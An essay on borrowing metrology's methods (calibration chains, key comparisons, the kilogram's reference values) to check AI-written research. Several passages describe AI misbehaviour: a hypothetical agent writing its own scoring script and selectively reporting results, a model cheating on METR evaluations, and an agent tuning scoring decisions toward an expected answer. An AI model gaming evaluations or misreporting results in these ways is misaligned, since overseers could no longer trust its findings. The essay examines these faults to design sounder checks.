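# Verifying AI-generated research when no better checker exists: methods from metrology

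## The calibration chain and where checking runs out

Much of metrology, the science of measurement, concerns how to establish that an instrument can be trusted. The usual method is to compare the instrument with a better one. When no better one exists, metrologists compare several top-level instruments with one another or devise tests that use an instrument to reveal its own error. AI systems now write and run research, including research on whether other AI systems are safe. Checking this research poses a similar problem when no person or other AI system is clearly a more reliable judge of the results. Metrologists have worked on their version of the problem for well over a century and have documented which errors their methods catch and which they miss.

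### From a shop scale to the kilogram

To check a grocer's scale, an inspector puts a 10-kilogram test weight on the pan and notes the reading. Strictly, "calibration" means only this comparison, not any later adjustment of the scale. The comparison is useful only if the test weight's mass is close to 10 kilograms. For this, the inspector relies on a calibration laboratory, which compared the weight with more accurate weights of its own. The laboratory in turn relies on a national metrology institute, such as the National Physical Laboratory in Britain or NIST in the United States. This series of comparisons is the calibration chain. A measurement is traceable when an unbroken, documented chain links it to the definition of the unit, with a stated uncertainty at every step.

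The measurand is the quantity that someone wants to determine, here the mass of a bag of apples. The scale measures force and converts it to mass. Gravity is weaker near the equator, so a scale adjusted in Helsinki and shipped to Singapore would show about 4 grams too little for every kilogram. This error is systematic, meaning that every reading would be low by the same proportion, so weighing the apples ten times would not help. Random error, such as that from draughts or vibration, differs from one reading to the next, and averaging reduces it by a factor of the square root of the number of readings. A test weight in Singapore would expose the gravity error, which is a large part of the reason for having test weights.

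Metrologists attach to each result a standard uncertainty, the spread of plausible error expressed as one standard deviation. If single readings of a test weight have a standard deviation of 2 grams, the average of 16 readings has a random uncertainty of 2/√16 = 0.5 grams. The weight's certificate gives a further standard uncertainty of 0.3 grams. Independent contributions combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the total is √(0.5² + 0.3²), or about 0.58 grams. With 1,600 readings the random part drops to 0.05 grams, but the total drops only to about 0.30, because more readings cannot reduce the uncertainty inherited from the calibration chain. The total also covers only the errors that somebody thought of, so it does not account for a chip the weight has lost since its last calibration.

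A common rule of thumb is to use a standard with less than a quarter of the uncertainty of the device under test. At a quarter, the combined uncertainty is √(1 + 1/16) times the device's own, an increase of about 3%, which most users can ignore. When the two are equally uncertain, the factor is √2, an increase of about 41%. Worse, a disagreement between them no longer shows which one is off.

The rule also shows why the chain has to stop. A scale good to 2 grams in 10 kilograms has a relative uncertainty of 2 parts in 10,000. Seven successive fourfold improvements bring that to roughly 1 part in 100 million, which is about as well as anyone can realize the kilogram. Actual chains have fewer and larger steps, but every chain ends at an instrument that nothing can improve on. Since 2019 the kilogram has been defined by a fixed value of the Planck constant instead of a master weight in a vault.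 Turning that definition into a mass still takes an apparatus such as a Kibble balance, which sets the weight of an object against an electromagnetic force. An experiment of this kind is called a primary standard. Although the definition is exact, the apparatus is not perfectly accurate, and no laboratory has a better one to check it against, so the national institutes compare theirs with one another in what are called key comparisons.

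### An agent's result and the script that scored it

An AI research agent is an AI system that carries out research steps, such as designing, coding, running or reporting experiments, with little human direction. Suppose a company asks an agent to make a language model more honest. The agent tries a new training method, tests the model on 500 prompts before the training and 500 after, and reports that the deception rate fell 6 points, from 20% to 14%. The agent also wrote part of the evaluation code, which is the software that tests an AI model and turns its behaviour into a score. It wrote the part that decides which replies count as deceptive.

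The data could be at fault. If some test prompts were also in the training data, the model may have learned those answers and nothing more general about honesty.

A small bug in the code could account for the entire improvement. For example, the retrained model might write longer replies, and the script might cut off 30% of them and count every truncated reply as honest. If honest and deceptive replies are equally likely to be cut off, a model that still deceives 20% of the time will score 0.20 × 0.70 = 14%.

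With 500 prompts on each side, chance in the choice of prompts gives the difference a standard uncertainty of about 2.4 points, well below the 6-point cut. This figure leaves out variation between training runs. Training again from a different random starting point would produce a somewhat different model, and if deception rates vary by 3 points (one standard deviation) from run to run, the standard uncertainty of the difference doubles to about 4.9 points. Selective reporting can also exaggerate a cut. An agent that tried twenty worthless methods, each against a fresh baseline, and reported only the best could expect an apparent cut of between 4 and 5 points from the choice of prompts alone.

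Finally, even if its code is flawless, the agent's script may measure the wrong quantity, or in metrological terms, the wrong measurand. It counts false statements, but the company wanted to know whether the model tries to mislead people. A model that hedges or declines to answer more often will make fewer false statements without being any less inclined to mislead.

More prompts and training runs would average out the random errors in this example. The other faults are systematic, so anyone who reruns the same script will reproduce them. One agent also wrote both the method and the script, so a single misunderstanding of what deception is can affect both.

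The result of a real evaluation can depend heavily on the scoring rule. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, summarizes a model's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model succeeds half the time. In June, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same standard setup. The time horizon was about 11.3 hours if the cheating attempts counted as failures, more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, and 71 hours if they were left out, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. METR found the problem because it checks for cheating. A script without that check would have counted the cheating attempts as successes and produced the highest figure without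 a warning. Errors in analysis can also affect results when no model cheats. In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting error that had affected its measurements, according to the change log of its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

### Who or what can check the result

Some research has a sound checker, meaning one that does not accept wrong answers. The best example is a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules of its logic, however unreliable the proof's author is. People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the theorem they care about, which is the measurand problem again, but that is far less work than checking the proof. No such program can confirm the 6-point result, because nobody can derive "this training method reduces deception" from axioms.

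More often the better checker is a person, who is slower. A researcher could label a few hundred of the model's replies by hand and compare the labels with the script's output. This is ordinary calibration, with the researcher as the test weight. METR checks its own runs for cheating in a similar way. Language models and keyword searches flag possible cases, staff also look for them by hand, and several human reviewers then settle the flagged cases. The roughly 1,000 runs of one evaluation could in theory finish in about a day, but with restarts, repairs and review they take at least one to two weeks.

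A person can serve as the better standard only while they judge independently of the agent. *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The researchers randomly chose which option the agent would favour, and the analysts went with that option 86% of the time. These decisions had more than one reasonable answer, so the analysts were not necessarily wrong. Still, someone who has worked through an analysis with an agent is a poor choice to check it afterwards.

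That leaves research for which there is no sound program and no person who is clearly a better judge than the agent. National laboratories have the same problem with their primary standards, so metrology's methods for the top of the calibration chain might help.

### Why the better checker is getting scarce

METR's results from November 2026 suggest that this situation will become common. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's evaluations of public models on abilities that matter for AI research and development, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would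 take people far longer than those in its original set. It found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but that models remained weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. Losing the human as a superior judge does little harm on tasks with checkable answers, because an automatic test can take over, but many research decisions have no such test.

METR included some tasks of that sort. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers score the designs, none of which they considered useful. The same article describes newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The two statements are hard to reconcile, though both place the models near the threshold at best. The agent in the deception example was also doing some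 evaluation design when it wrote its own scoring script.

The human check still works for now, because METR's researchers can tell when a design is not good enough. It will stop working when designs are good enough that competent researchers disagree about them, and designs have moved in that direction over one year. Newsroom America reports that METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

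METR's time-horizon measurements already face a version of this problem. Human working times serve as the test weight. METR pays professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average to attempt the tasks, takes the geometric mean of their successful times, and fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the human time. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, pointed out in March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that long tasks rely on guesses instead of measured times more often than shorter ones do. She gave the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon of about 12 hours had a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Longer tasks, like those in the November update, raise that limit, but for each one METR must either time a person who can finish it or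 rely on another guess.

ErnestScribbler's reanalysis from late November, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), separates the two kinds of error in these human times. Carrying the uncertainty of the human times through the calculation widened the intervals around the time horizons by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, because if every horizon is wrong by the same factor, the trend line on a logarithmic chart shifts up or down but keeps its slope. An error that grows with the length of the task would change the slope. That could happen if METR had recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test without more data from METR.

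Better access to evidence does not necessarily make someone a better judge either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential evidence about how much AI speeds up AI research inside the company. Much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations remained significantly uncertain. Outsiders are in an even worse position because the redactions removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

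### Measurement terms and their possible counterparts

To compare their standards, national laboratories often take turns measuring the same object, called the travelling standard, and calculate a reference value from their results. The table below applies these terms to the deception example, as an analogy that has yet to be tested. Laboratories build much of their apparatus separately, whereas agents that run on the same underlying model may make the same mistakes. If every team tests the same two models, the comparison can reveal faulty scoring, but finding out whether the training method works a second time requires repeating the training.

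| Term in metrology | Meaning | Possible counterpart in the deception example |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | An institute that measures with its own apparatus | A team or AI agent that writes its own evaluation code |
| Travelling standard | An object that the laboratories pass round and measure in turn | The model before training and the model after it, which every team tests |
| Measurand | The quantity that the measurement should determine | The difference in deception rate, under one written definition and for one stated population of prompts |
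| Stated uncertainty | The spread of plausible error that a laboratory attaches to its result | An error bar that covers the choice of prompts and doubtful scoring decisions |
| Reference value | A value calculated from the participants' own results | A combined estimate calculated from all the teams' results |

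## How national laboratories compare their standards, and the case of the kilogram

The kilogram is a good example of how such comparisons work. Since its redefinition in 2019, national laboratories have compared their primary standards for it three times under written rules, and have published each round in enough detail for an outsider to redo the arithmetic. They have also had to deal with a disagreement, because in the first two rounds the results from the two most precise laboratories differed by more than their stated uncertainties could comfortably explain.

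### From protocol to published report

The International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM) sets the general rules for measurement comparisons. Under its guidelines (CIPM, 2021), a pilot laboratory organizes each comparison, collects the results and writes the report. Committees of specialists choose what to compare and approve the reports. For the kilogram, the committee is the Consultative Committee for Mass and Related Quantities (CCM), and the pilot is the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) near Paris, which also takes part with its own apparatus.

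Before the measurements start, the pilot draws up a technical protocol. It covers the travelling standards and how to handle them, the quantity to measure, the main sources of uncertainty that participants must evaluate, the timetable, and the method for calculating the reference value. Fixing that method in advance matters because different ways of averaging give different reference values, and anyone who chooses afterwards can see which laboratories each one favours. Each laboratory decides how to realize its own standard, because the comparison is meant to test the standards as the institutes actually realize them, including differences in method.

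The order of events was slightly less strict in 2019. *CCM.M-K8.2019 First CCM key comparison of kg realizations* (Stock, 2021) dates the protocol to 21 October, after the BIPM had already measured its own standard on its Kibble balance. The weighings that linked the laboratories to one another began only in November. To enter, a laboratory needed a standard uncertainty below 200 micrograms (µg) at 1 kg and a peer-reviewed paper with a detailed uncertainty budget (a list of error sources and their sizes).

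In some comparisons a single object goes round all the participants. The kilogram comparison has a star pattern instead, which Stock, Conceição and colleagues (2020), in *Report on the CCM key comparison of kilogram realizations CCM.M-K8.2019*, describe in detail. Each of seven institutes determined the mass of one or two of its own 1 kg standards with its primary experiment. Six of them then sent their standards to the BIPM, which was the seventh. Staff there weighed the standards against one another in vacuum, in six overlapping groups, and obtained 360 mass differences. Comparing two nearly equal masses is much easier than measuring one from scratch. The BIPM's weighings had an uncertainty of about 2 µg, against about 12 µg for the best primary experiment. (One microgram in a kilogram is one part in a billion.)

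Each standard therefore had two values, one from its owner's primary experiment and one from the BIPM's weighings. The differences between these two values are the data of the comparison. If two institutes' experiments agreed perfectly, the difference would be the same for both.

Standards can gain or lose mass in transit, so the participants were to weigh theirs before and after the trip. The largest change in 2019 was a loss of 8.5 µg in a scratched American cylinder. Pandemic travel restrictions kept the Chinese, Japanese and Korean standards from returning in time, and the analysts assumed these were about as stable as the others.

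Participants send their results to the pilot, normally within six weeks of finishing, and a value without a complete uncertainty budget does not count. They first see one another's results in Draft A, a confidential report that the pilot prepares once everyone has confirmed their figures. Some reports for the 2019 comparison took up to six months. The last arrived on 29 May 2020, about three months after the BIPM had finished its weighings, and during that time the secrecy of the results depended on the pilot. The blinding is also weakened because a laboratory that has owned a platinum-iridium cylinder for years normally has an older calibration of it, and so has some idea of what its new experiment should find.

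Draft A identifies every participant by name and proposes a reference value. Once all participants have agreed to it, it becomes Draft B and goes to the consultative committee. After approval it appears in a public database as the final report, with every participant's result. An institute that only wants to test itself can take part in "pilot study" mode. Its result then does not count towards the reference value, and the database does not name it. The institute has to choose this mode before the measurements start, so it cannot base the choice on its result.

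A poor result can affect an institute's business. National institutes publish claims in a database about how accurately they can calibrate. If a comparison contradicts a claim, the institute's regional metrology organization has ninety days to submit a plan for correcting the problem. If the plan has not worked within six months after the problem was detected, the organization must ask for the claim to be greyed out in the database. Institutes that missed a comparison can join a later regional one, which should include at least two of the original participants to link the two comparisons. The regional results do not change the original reference value.

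### Corrections, withdrawals and outliers

If the pilot notices that one result is far from the rest, the CIPM rules require it to ask the laboratory to check for numerical errors, without revealing the size or direction of the discrepancy. If the laboratory finds no error, the result stands. A laboratory that knew it was 40 µg low could keep looking for mistakes until the corrections added up to 40 µg, and then stop. A company that compares evaluation scripts from several AI agents would need the same precaution, because an agent that learns the deception rate from its script is 5 points too high can probably find a doubtful scoring decision to change.

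The consultative committees add rules of their own. For length measurements, *Guide to preparation of Key Comparison Reports in Dimensional Metrology* (Lewis and Coveney, 2020) gives the laboratory four weeks to reply and rules out repeated attempts. The committee for photometry and radiometry, which deals with measurements of light, has the pilot circulate all the uncertainty budgets before anyone sees the results (CCPR, 2019). Participants can question one another's budgets anonymously through the pilot. A laboratory may then revise its overall uncertainty, but only upwards.

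The pilot laboratory in a photometry comparison also circulates each laboratory's measurements divided by that laboratory's average. Participants can then see whether a lamp changed in transit or one reading is out of line with the others, but not whether a laboratory reads high or low overall, so nobody can use these figures to adjust their results towards the majority.

Once Draft A has gone out, a laboratory cannot withdraw a result because it looks bad. CIPM allows a value to be changed or removed for causes outside the laboratory's performance, such as a travelling standard that drifted, but only if all participants agree. Laboratories can still correct reporting errors such as a wrong prefix. The committees differ on other mistakes. In length measurement, the pilot may accept the correction of a numerical blunder, which the final report must then describe. In photometry, the reported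 result stays unchanged even if the laboratory proves it wrong. The correction goes into an appendix, and the pilot may leave the result out when calculating the reference value.

An outlier can stay in the report under the laboratory's name without affecting the reference value. CCPR's example of an obvious outlier is a result whose deviation exceeds three times its expanded uncertainty, or about six standard uncertainties. The pilot laboratory proposes excluding the result from the reference value without identifying the laboratory that produced it. A laboratory that considers its result unrepresentative can ask for a new comparison with one other institute, which counts as a separate exercise. CIPM settles disputes that the participants and committees cannot resolve.

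One case from the 2024 kilogram comparison did not fit these rules neatly. *Realization of the kilogram* (Stock, Conceição and colleagues, 2026) reports that the results for two standards from NIM, the Chinese institute, differed by 195 µg. NIM rechecked its figures and found nothing wrong. One of the standards might have lost mass before NIM first tested its stability. Nobody could confirm this, but the pilot and NIM agreed to leave its result out. CIPM asks for a clear failure of the travelling standard, and here the failure was only a hypothesis. The report still gives the discarded value, so readers can check how much the decision mattered. Using it would have moved the reference value by only about 1 µg.

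### Two ways to realize a kilogram

A comparison is more informative when the participants use methods based on different physical principles, because the same mistake is then less likely to affect them all. CCM's *Guide to the Consensus Value of the kilogram* (2025) describes the two methods in use.

A Kibble balance works in two steps. In the first, a current I through a coil in a magnetic field holds up the object, so that

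m × g = B × L × I,

where m is the mass, g the local acceleration of gravity, B the strength of the field and L the length of the wire. Nobody can measure B × L accurately enough, so the second step eliminates it. The coil moves through the same field at a speed v, which induces a voltage U = B × L × v. Combining the two equations gives

m = U × I / (g × v).

Quantum standards for voltage and resistance link the electrical quantities, and therefore the mass, to the Planck constant. NIM's joule balance is a variant of this method.

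The other method calculates the number of atoms in a nearly perfect sphere cut from a single crystal of silicon-28. The atoms form a regular lattice with eight atoms to each cubic cell, so a sphere of volume V with cells of width a contains 8V/a³ atoms. Multiplying by the mass of one silicon atom, which physicists know in terms of the Planck constant, gives the mass of the sphere's core. The laboratory then corrects for defects in the crystal and adds the mass of the thin surface layers.

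An error in the value of gravity would affect only the balances, and an error in the spacing of silicon atoms would affect only the spheres. Laboratories that use the same method are less independent of each other than the two methods are. In 2019 the Japanese institute NMIJ and the German institute PTB used spheres from the same international collaboration, although PTB also had one of its own. They remeasured only the volumes and surface layers. The BIPM and the Korean institute KRISS both relied on voltage standards made by NIST, another participant.

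The clearest case of one laboratory's result depending on another's came in 2024, when CMS/ITRI of Taiwan joined the comparison. It measured only the surface layer of its sphere. The sphere's volume, lattice spacing and molar mass were traceable to PTB, as were the reference samples for the surface measurement. Its result did not count towards the reference value, but the stated reason was that Taiwan is an Associate, not a member, of the international metrology organization, and the CIPM rules normally exclude Associates' results.

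CIPM's guidelines have no explicit rule for leaving out a participant that gets its traceability from another participant. A committee could adopt one, since the protocol determines how to calculate the reference value. CCPR comes closest to having such a rule, because it requires every participant in its key comparisons to realize its scale independently.

### Working through the 2019 results

Let xᵢ be the result of laboratory i, in this case the mass it assigns to a 1 kg standard minus the mass that the BIPM assigns to the same object. Let uᵢ be the standard uncertainty of that result. The reference value is a weighted mean in which each result has a weight of 1/uᵢ²:

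x_ref = Σ(xᵢ/uᵢ²) / Σ(1/uᵢ²)

u_ref = 1 / √Σ(1/uᵢ²)

A laboratory with half the uncertainty of another gets four times the weight in the mean. If the errors are independent and the stated uncertainties are right, this weighting gives the mean the smallest possible uncertainty.

A laboratory's degree of equivalence consists of its deviation from the reference value and the expanded uncertainty of that deviation, which is roughly a 95% margin:

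dᵢ = xᵢ − x_ref

U(dᵢ) = 2 × √(uᵢ² − u_ref²)

The sign is minus because the laboratory's own result is part of the reference value and shifts that value towards it. For a laboratory whose result is not included in the mean, such as CMS/ITRI, the sign is plus, as is usual when combining uncertainties.

Finally, the statistic Q measures whether the results scatter more than their uncertainties would lead one to expect:

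Q = Σ (xᵢ − x_ref)² / uᵢ²

For n laboratories with independent errors and correct uncertainties, Q follows a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, so it averages n − 1. With seven laboratories it averages 6 and exceeds 12.6 only 5% of the time.

| Institute | Method | Result xᵢ (µg) | Uncertainty uᵢ (µg) | Weight | Deviation dᵢ (µg) | Contribution to Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
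| BIPM (international) | Kibble balance | +6.4 | 49.1 | 2% | +25.2 | 0.26 |
| KRISS (South Korea) | Kibble balance | +53.6 | 107.2 | 0.5% | +72.4 | 0.46 |
| NIM (China) | Joule balance | −30.5 | 45.6 | 3% | −11.7 | 0.07 |
| NIST (United States) | Kibble balance | −18.5 | 27.0 | 8% | +0.3 | 0.00 |
| NMIJ (Japan) | Silicon sphere | −16.6 | 21.4 | 12% | +2.2 | 0.01 |
| NRC (Canada) | Kibble balance | −3.4 | 11.8 | 41% | +15.4 | 1.70 |
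| PTB (Germany) | Silicon sphere | −39.9 | 12.8 | 34% | −21.0 | 2.69 |

The values of 1/uᵢ² add up to 0.0178, so the reference value has a standard uncertainty of 1/√0.0178, or 7.5 µg. The reference value is −18.8 µg, though recalculating it from the rounded figures in the table gives −18.9. Q is about 5.2.

Stock and colleagues give 7.8 for the 2019 comparison because they divided by the uncertainty of each deviation instead of the laboratory's own uncertainty. Calculated their way, the statistic averages 7 for seven laboratories, so it does not quite match the distribution with 6 degrees of freedom that they compared it with. In the 2024 report they divided by the laboratory's own uncertainty. The 2019 results pass the test with either method.

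The full set of results passes the test, but the NRC and PTB results, which together carry about three quarters of the weight, disagree. They differ by 36.5 µg, and the standard uncertainty of this difference is √(11.8² + 12.8²), or 17.4 µg, so the difference is 2.1 times its uncertainty. For these two laboratories alone, Q would be 4.4, above the 5% limit of 3.8 for a pair. The other five results add only about 0.8 to Q but raise the limit to 12.6. Stock and colleagues acknowledge that these two results, the most precise in the set, do not agree.

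Much therefore depends on whether PTB or NRC is closer to the truth. Without PTB the weighted mean would be −8.0 µg, and without NRC it would be −29.4 µg. The official value lies between these, and its stated uncertainty of 7.5 µg does not account for the conflict. Because the results passed the consistency test, the usual procedure would not have required a larger uncertainty. If they had failed, under the CCPR rules the pilot laboratory would have proposed adding the same extra variance to every result until the set passed. This is one way to allow for dark uncertainty, which is scatter that the stated uncertainties do not explain.

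The formula also gives more influence to a laboratory that understates its uncertainty. As a precaution, CCPR caps the weights. It averages the uncertainties that are no larger than the median and treats any uncertainty below this average as equal to it. Applied to the 2019 kilogram results, the rule would set a minimum uncertainty of about 18 µg and cut the combined weight of NRC and PTB to 57%. The reference value would stay at about −18.9 µg, since the two laboratories' results lie on opposite sides of it. The cap limits the influence of an overconfident laboratory but can't determine which of two disagreeing laboratories is wrong.

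A BIPM document on a proposed revision of the guidelines cites a provision that lets a committee omit the reference value in exceptional cases, when it finds one inappropriate for technical reasons. The comparison's report then compares the laboratories only in pairs.

### The consensus value

Laboratories' results already disagreed before the kilogram was redefined. In 2017, an international task group combined eight measurements to set a figure for the Planck constant, but the measurements were not statistically consistent. The results from NIST's Kibble balance and the silicon-sphere collaboration both had small uncertainties but differed by four times their combined standard uncertainty. In its 2017 recommendation, quoted in *Update from CCM WG-M* (Stock, 2021), the CCM acknowledged that the most precise measurements fail the chi-squared test. It still expected the combined figure to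 be suitable for the most demanding applications, but asked laboratories to base their calibrations on a consensus value until their experiments agreed better.

Without an agreed consensus value, weights calibrated from Canada's experiment and from Germany's would have differed by tens of micrograms. That difference is far too small to matter in everyday trade, but it would make the most accurate calibrations less comparable. The consensus value lets laboratories issue compatible calibrations before anyone knows which experiment is inaccurate.

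The consensus value is an offset from the mass of the old master kilogram, the International Prototype. The BIPM preserves that mass with twelve platinum-iridium working standards. It uses six of them routinely, three once a year and three only once every five years, to detect changes caused by use. In 2019 the BIPM found, by comparison with the best-protected standards, that others had gained about 8 µg in five years, mostly through contamination. It can correct for such drift and so put comparisons from different years on one scale.

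The BIPM lists three sources of data for the first consensus value, which took effect in February 2021: the old kilogram itself, a 2016 pilot study and the 2019 comparison. Their plain average led to an offset of −2 µg. The second value, −7 µg, took effect in March 2023.

Stock and Davidson (2026), in *Report on the Calculation of the CCM Consensus Value for the Kilogram*, calculated the third consensus value from the comparisons of 2019, 2021 and 2024. The reference values were −18.8, −15.2 and −10.7 µg, and their plain average is −14.9 µg, with a standard uncertainty of 4.7 µg. Adopting this average would have changed the previous value by 7.9 µg. Under the CCM's rules, a review can limit any change to 5 µg to keep the world's mass scale stable when an experiment changes or a new laboratory joins. The CCM's task group applied the limit, and the value in force since 1 March 2026 is −12 µg.

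The CCM set the consensus value's official standard uncertainty at 20 µg before the calculation, to be raised only if a statistical analysis called for it. According to the CCM guide, 20 µg is typical of a mature experiment and large enough to bring the most accurate experiments into agreement. The BIPM also notes that the consensus value was meant to deal with inconsistent results, not to reduce the uncertainty.

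The individual results, the three reference values and the corrections for drift are measurements, although the reference values depend on how each laboratory assessed its own uncertainty. The use of the three latest rounds, their equal weight in the average, the 5 µg limit, the 20 µg uncertainty and the exclusion of Associates are policy choices. Here the policy barely distorted the measurement, since −12 µg is only 2.9 µg from the calculated average, a difference smaller than that average's own uncertainty. Stock and Davidson print both figures and explain the difference, so a user who needs the best estimate can still find it.

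The CCM intends to stop using the consensus value once the experiments agree well enough. One criterion is that at least five experiments give consistent results in two consecutive comparisons.

### An error behind part of the disagreement

The gap between NRC and PTB grew in the second comparison and shrank in the third.

| Comparison | Participants | NRC (µg) | PTB (µg) | Gap (µg) | Uncertainty of gap (µg) | Reference value (µg) |
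|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 7 | −3.4 | −39.9 | 36.5 | 17.4 | −18.8 ± 7.5 |
| 2021 | 9 | +3.8 | −46.3 | 50.1 | 18.1 | −15.2 ± 7.4 |
| 2024 | 10 | +9.5 | −18.5 | 28.0 | 18.1 | −10.7 ± 6.4 |

In 2021 the gap was 2.8 times its uncertainty, yet Q for all nine laboratories was 8.9, below the limit of 15.5. By 2024 the gap was 1.5 times its uncertainty. NIST had meanwhile halved its own uncertainty after a detailed investigation of its balance, so the reference value depended less on two laboratories.

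Part of the improvement came from correcting an error that PTB found in its own work. PTB determines the surface layers on its silicon spheres partly by X-ray fluorescence, in which X-rays make the surface atoms emit their own radiation. The software that fitted the spectra was sometimes unstable. It overestimated the background from scattered X-rays and therefore underestimated the oxygen on the surface. Stock and colleagues report that the revised analysis added about 14 µg to the surface layers, and a related volume correction added 1 µg. Without these corrections, the 2024 gap would have been about 43 µg. PTB's older data indicate that a similar error affected its results in 2019 and 2021.

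The laboratories had known of the disagreement for years before this explanation emerged. A gap of about 41 µg was already present in the 2017 data. The comparisons could not show whether the Canadian balance, the German spheres or both were off, so PTB had to examine its own X-ray system to find out. A comparison with NMIJ, which used the same method but analysed the surface differently, might have narrowed the search. NMIJ's 2019 result was 23 µg above PTB's, but the uncertainty of that difference was 25 µg, too large to prove anything. The comparisons probably still helped, since according to the CCM guide the laboratories have made a concerted effort to find the source of their disagreement.

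The correction accounts for only about half of the roughly 28 µg rise in PTB's result between 2021 and 2024. PTB and the BIPM have also disagreed in all three rounds about the difference in mass between PTB's two travelling standards, by 24 µg in 2019, 14 µg in 2021 and about 12 µg in 2024. Attempts in 2023 and 2024 to find the cause were inconclusive.

Stock and Davidson averaged the reference values as originally published, so the X-ray error still affects the consensus calculation. If PTB's results were 15 µg too low in both earlier rounds, the reference values for 2019 and 2021 should be about 5 and 4 µg higher. The average of the three reference values would then be −11.8 µg, almost exactly the adopted figure. The match is a coincidence, because the limit on changes is meant to keep the scale steady and has nothing to do with the error.

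The disagreement was visible because NRC weighs with a Kibble balance, which an error in the X-ray analysis of silicon surfaces cannot affect. A comparison with CMS/ITRI would not have exposed the error, because its reference samples came from PTB. If PTB had not found the mistake, the Taiwanese result would probably have contained it too, bringing the two laboratories' results closer together. An error common to all ten participants would have caused no disagreement between them, and physicists have more than once agreed on a value that later proved wrong.

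## When measured constants agreed and were wrong

Physicists have long measured constants such as the speed of light with steadily increasing precision, so later experiments can be used to check earlier ones. If the early error bars were realistic, later values should fall outside them about as often as statistics predicts.

### How often later results are a surprise

Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff made this comparison in 1986. *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (Hammitt and Shlyakhter, 1999) describes their measure, the "surprise index", as the share of new results that lie more than 2.3 of the old standard deviations from the old result. The index should be about 2% if errors follow a normal distribution and the new result is close to the truth. Henrion and Fischhoff found values between about 10% and 40%.

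The 2% benchmark is a little strict because a new result has its own error. If the new result were no more precise than the old one, even correctly estimated error bars would produce an index of about 10%. That could explain the lowest figures but not 40%. The official recommended values show the same pattern. Their stated uncertainties kept shrinking, yet new values often fell outside the previous range.

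In *Not Normal*, Bailey (2016) analysed a much larger set of 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medicine, nuclear and particle physics, and interlaboratory comparisons in fields from chemistry to toxicology. With normally distributed errors, two results should differ by more than five standard uncertainties about once in 1.7 million cases. Bailey found such differences up to 100,000 times as often, or about once in 17 cases. Medical researchers generally judged their uncertainties as well as physicists did. Physicists reduce theirs faster, however, which lets particle physicists require five standard deviations before they announce a discovery. They adopted this rule after failing to confirm many weaker signals.

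One reason for the excess is how laboratories estimate their error bars. Youden (1961), in *Systematic errors in physical constants*, observed that experimenters often base their stated error on a series of readings taken under carefully controlled conditions. Such readings do not reveal systematic errors, and Youden found that differences between laboratories were almost always a large multiple of their stated errors. Other errors have causes that nobody considered. Bailey gives the example of LEP, a particle collider near Geneva that was disturbed by passing trains.

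Hammitt and Shlyakhter describe a model that allows for this overconfidence. It assumes that the true spread of errors is the stated spread multiplied by a factor of one or more, which varies from case to case. In the version that fits physical measurements, about 25% of results lie more than two stated standard deviations from the true value, instead of 5%. For forecasts of population and energy use, the share is almost half. Weather forecasters do much better because they make many similar forecasts and soon find out whether they were right, while someone who measures a constant may wait decades to find out.

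### Millikan's electron charge

In the 1910s Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron by watching tiny oil drops move through air. A falling drop soon reaches a steady speed v₁, at which air resistance balances its weight. For a drop of radius r and density ρ, in air of viscosity η, and ignoring small corrections,

(4/3) π r³ ρ g = 6 π η r v₁.

This equation gives the radius, which is proportional to the square root of η. Millikan then switched on an electric field E that pulled the charged drop upwards at speed v₂. The electric force now balanced the weight plus the air resistance, so the charge q was

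q = 6 π η r (v₁ + v₂) / E.

The drop's radius r is proportional to the square root of the viscosity η, so the calculated charge is proportional to η to the power 3/2. A viscosity that is 0.4% too low therefore makes the charge 0.6% too low. Timing more drops would not reduce this error. A second laboratory with its own apparatus would have confirmed Millikan's result if it had taken the viscosity from the same published source.

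Millikan's figure was about 0.6% too low, roughly three times his stated error, mainly because his value for the viscosity of air was wrong. The first sign of trouble came from a method that does not involve air. DuMond, who took part in the episode, recalled it in 1965 in *Pilgrims' Progress in Search of the Fundamental Constants*. Physicists in the United States and France had measured the wavelengths of certain X-rays with finely ruled gratings. By reflecting the same X-rays from a crystal, they could calculate the spacing of its atoms, and hence the volume of the crystal's repeating unit. The crystal's density then gave the mass of one unit, and comparing that with the molar mass gave the number of units in a mole. Chemists already knew the total charge of a mole of electrons, and dividing it by this number gave the charge of one electron. The silicon spheres that laboratories now use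 for the kilogram rely on the same kind of atom counting.

The X-ray figure was almost 0.6% above Millikan's. Millikan defended his value for a long time, arguing that X-rays sample only the surface of a crystal, where the spacing might differ from that inside. DuMond, then at Millikan's institute, worked with V. L. Bollman and others on experiments that ruled this out, and in 1936 Millikan accepted that his value had to change.

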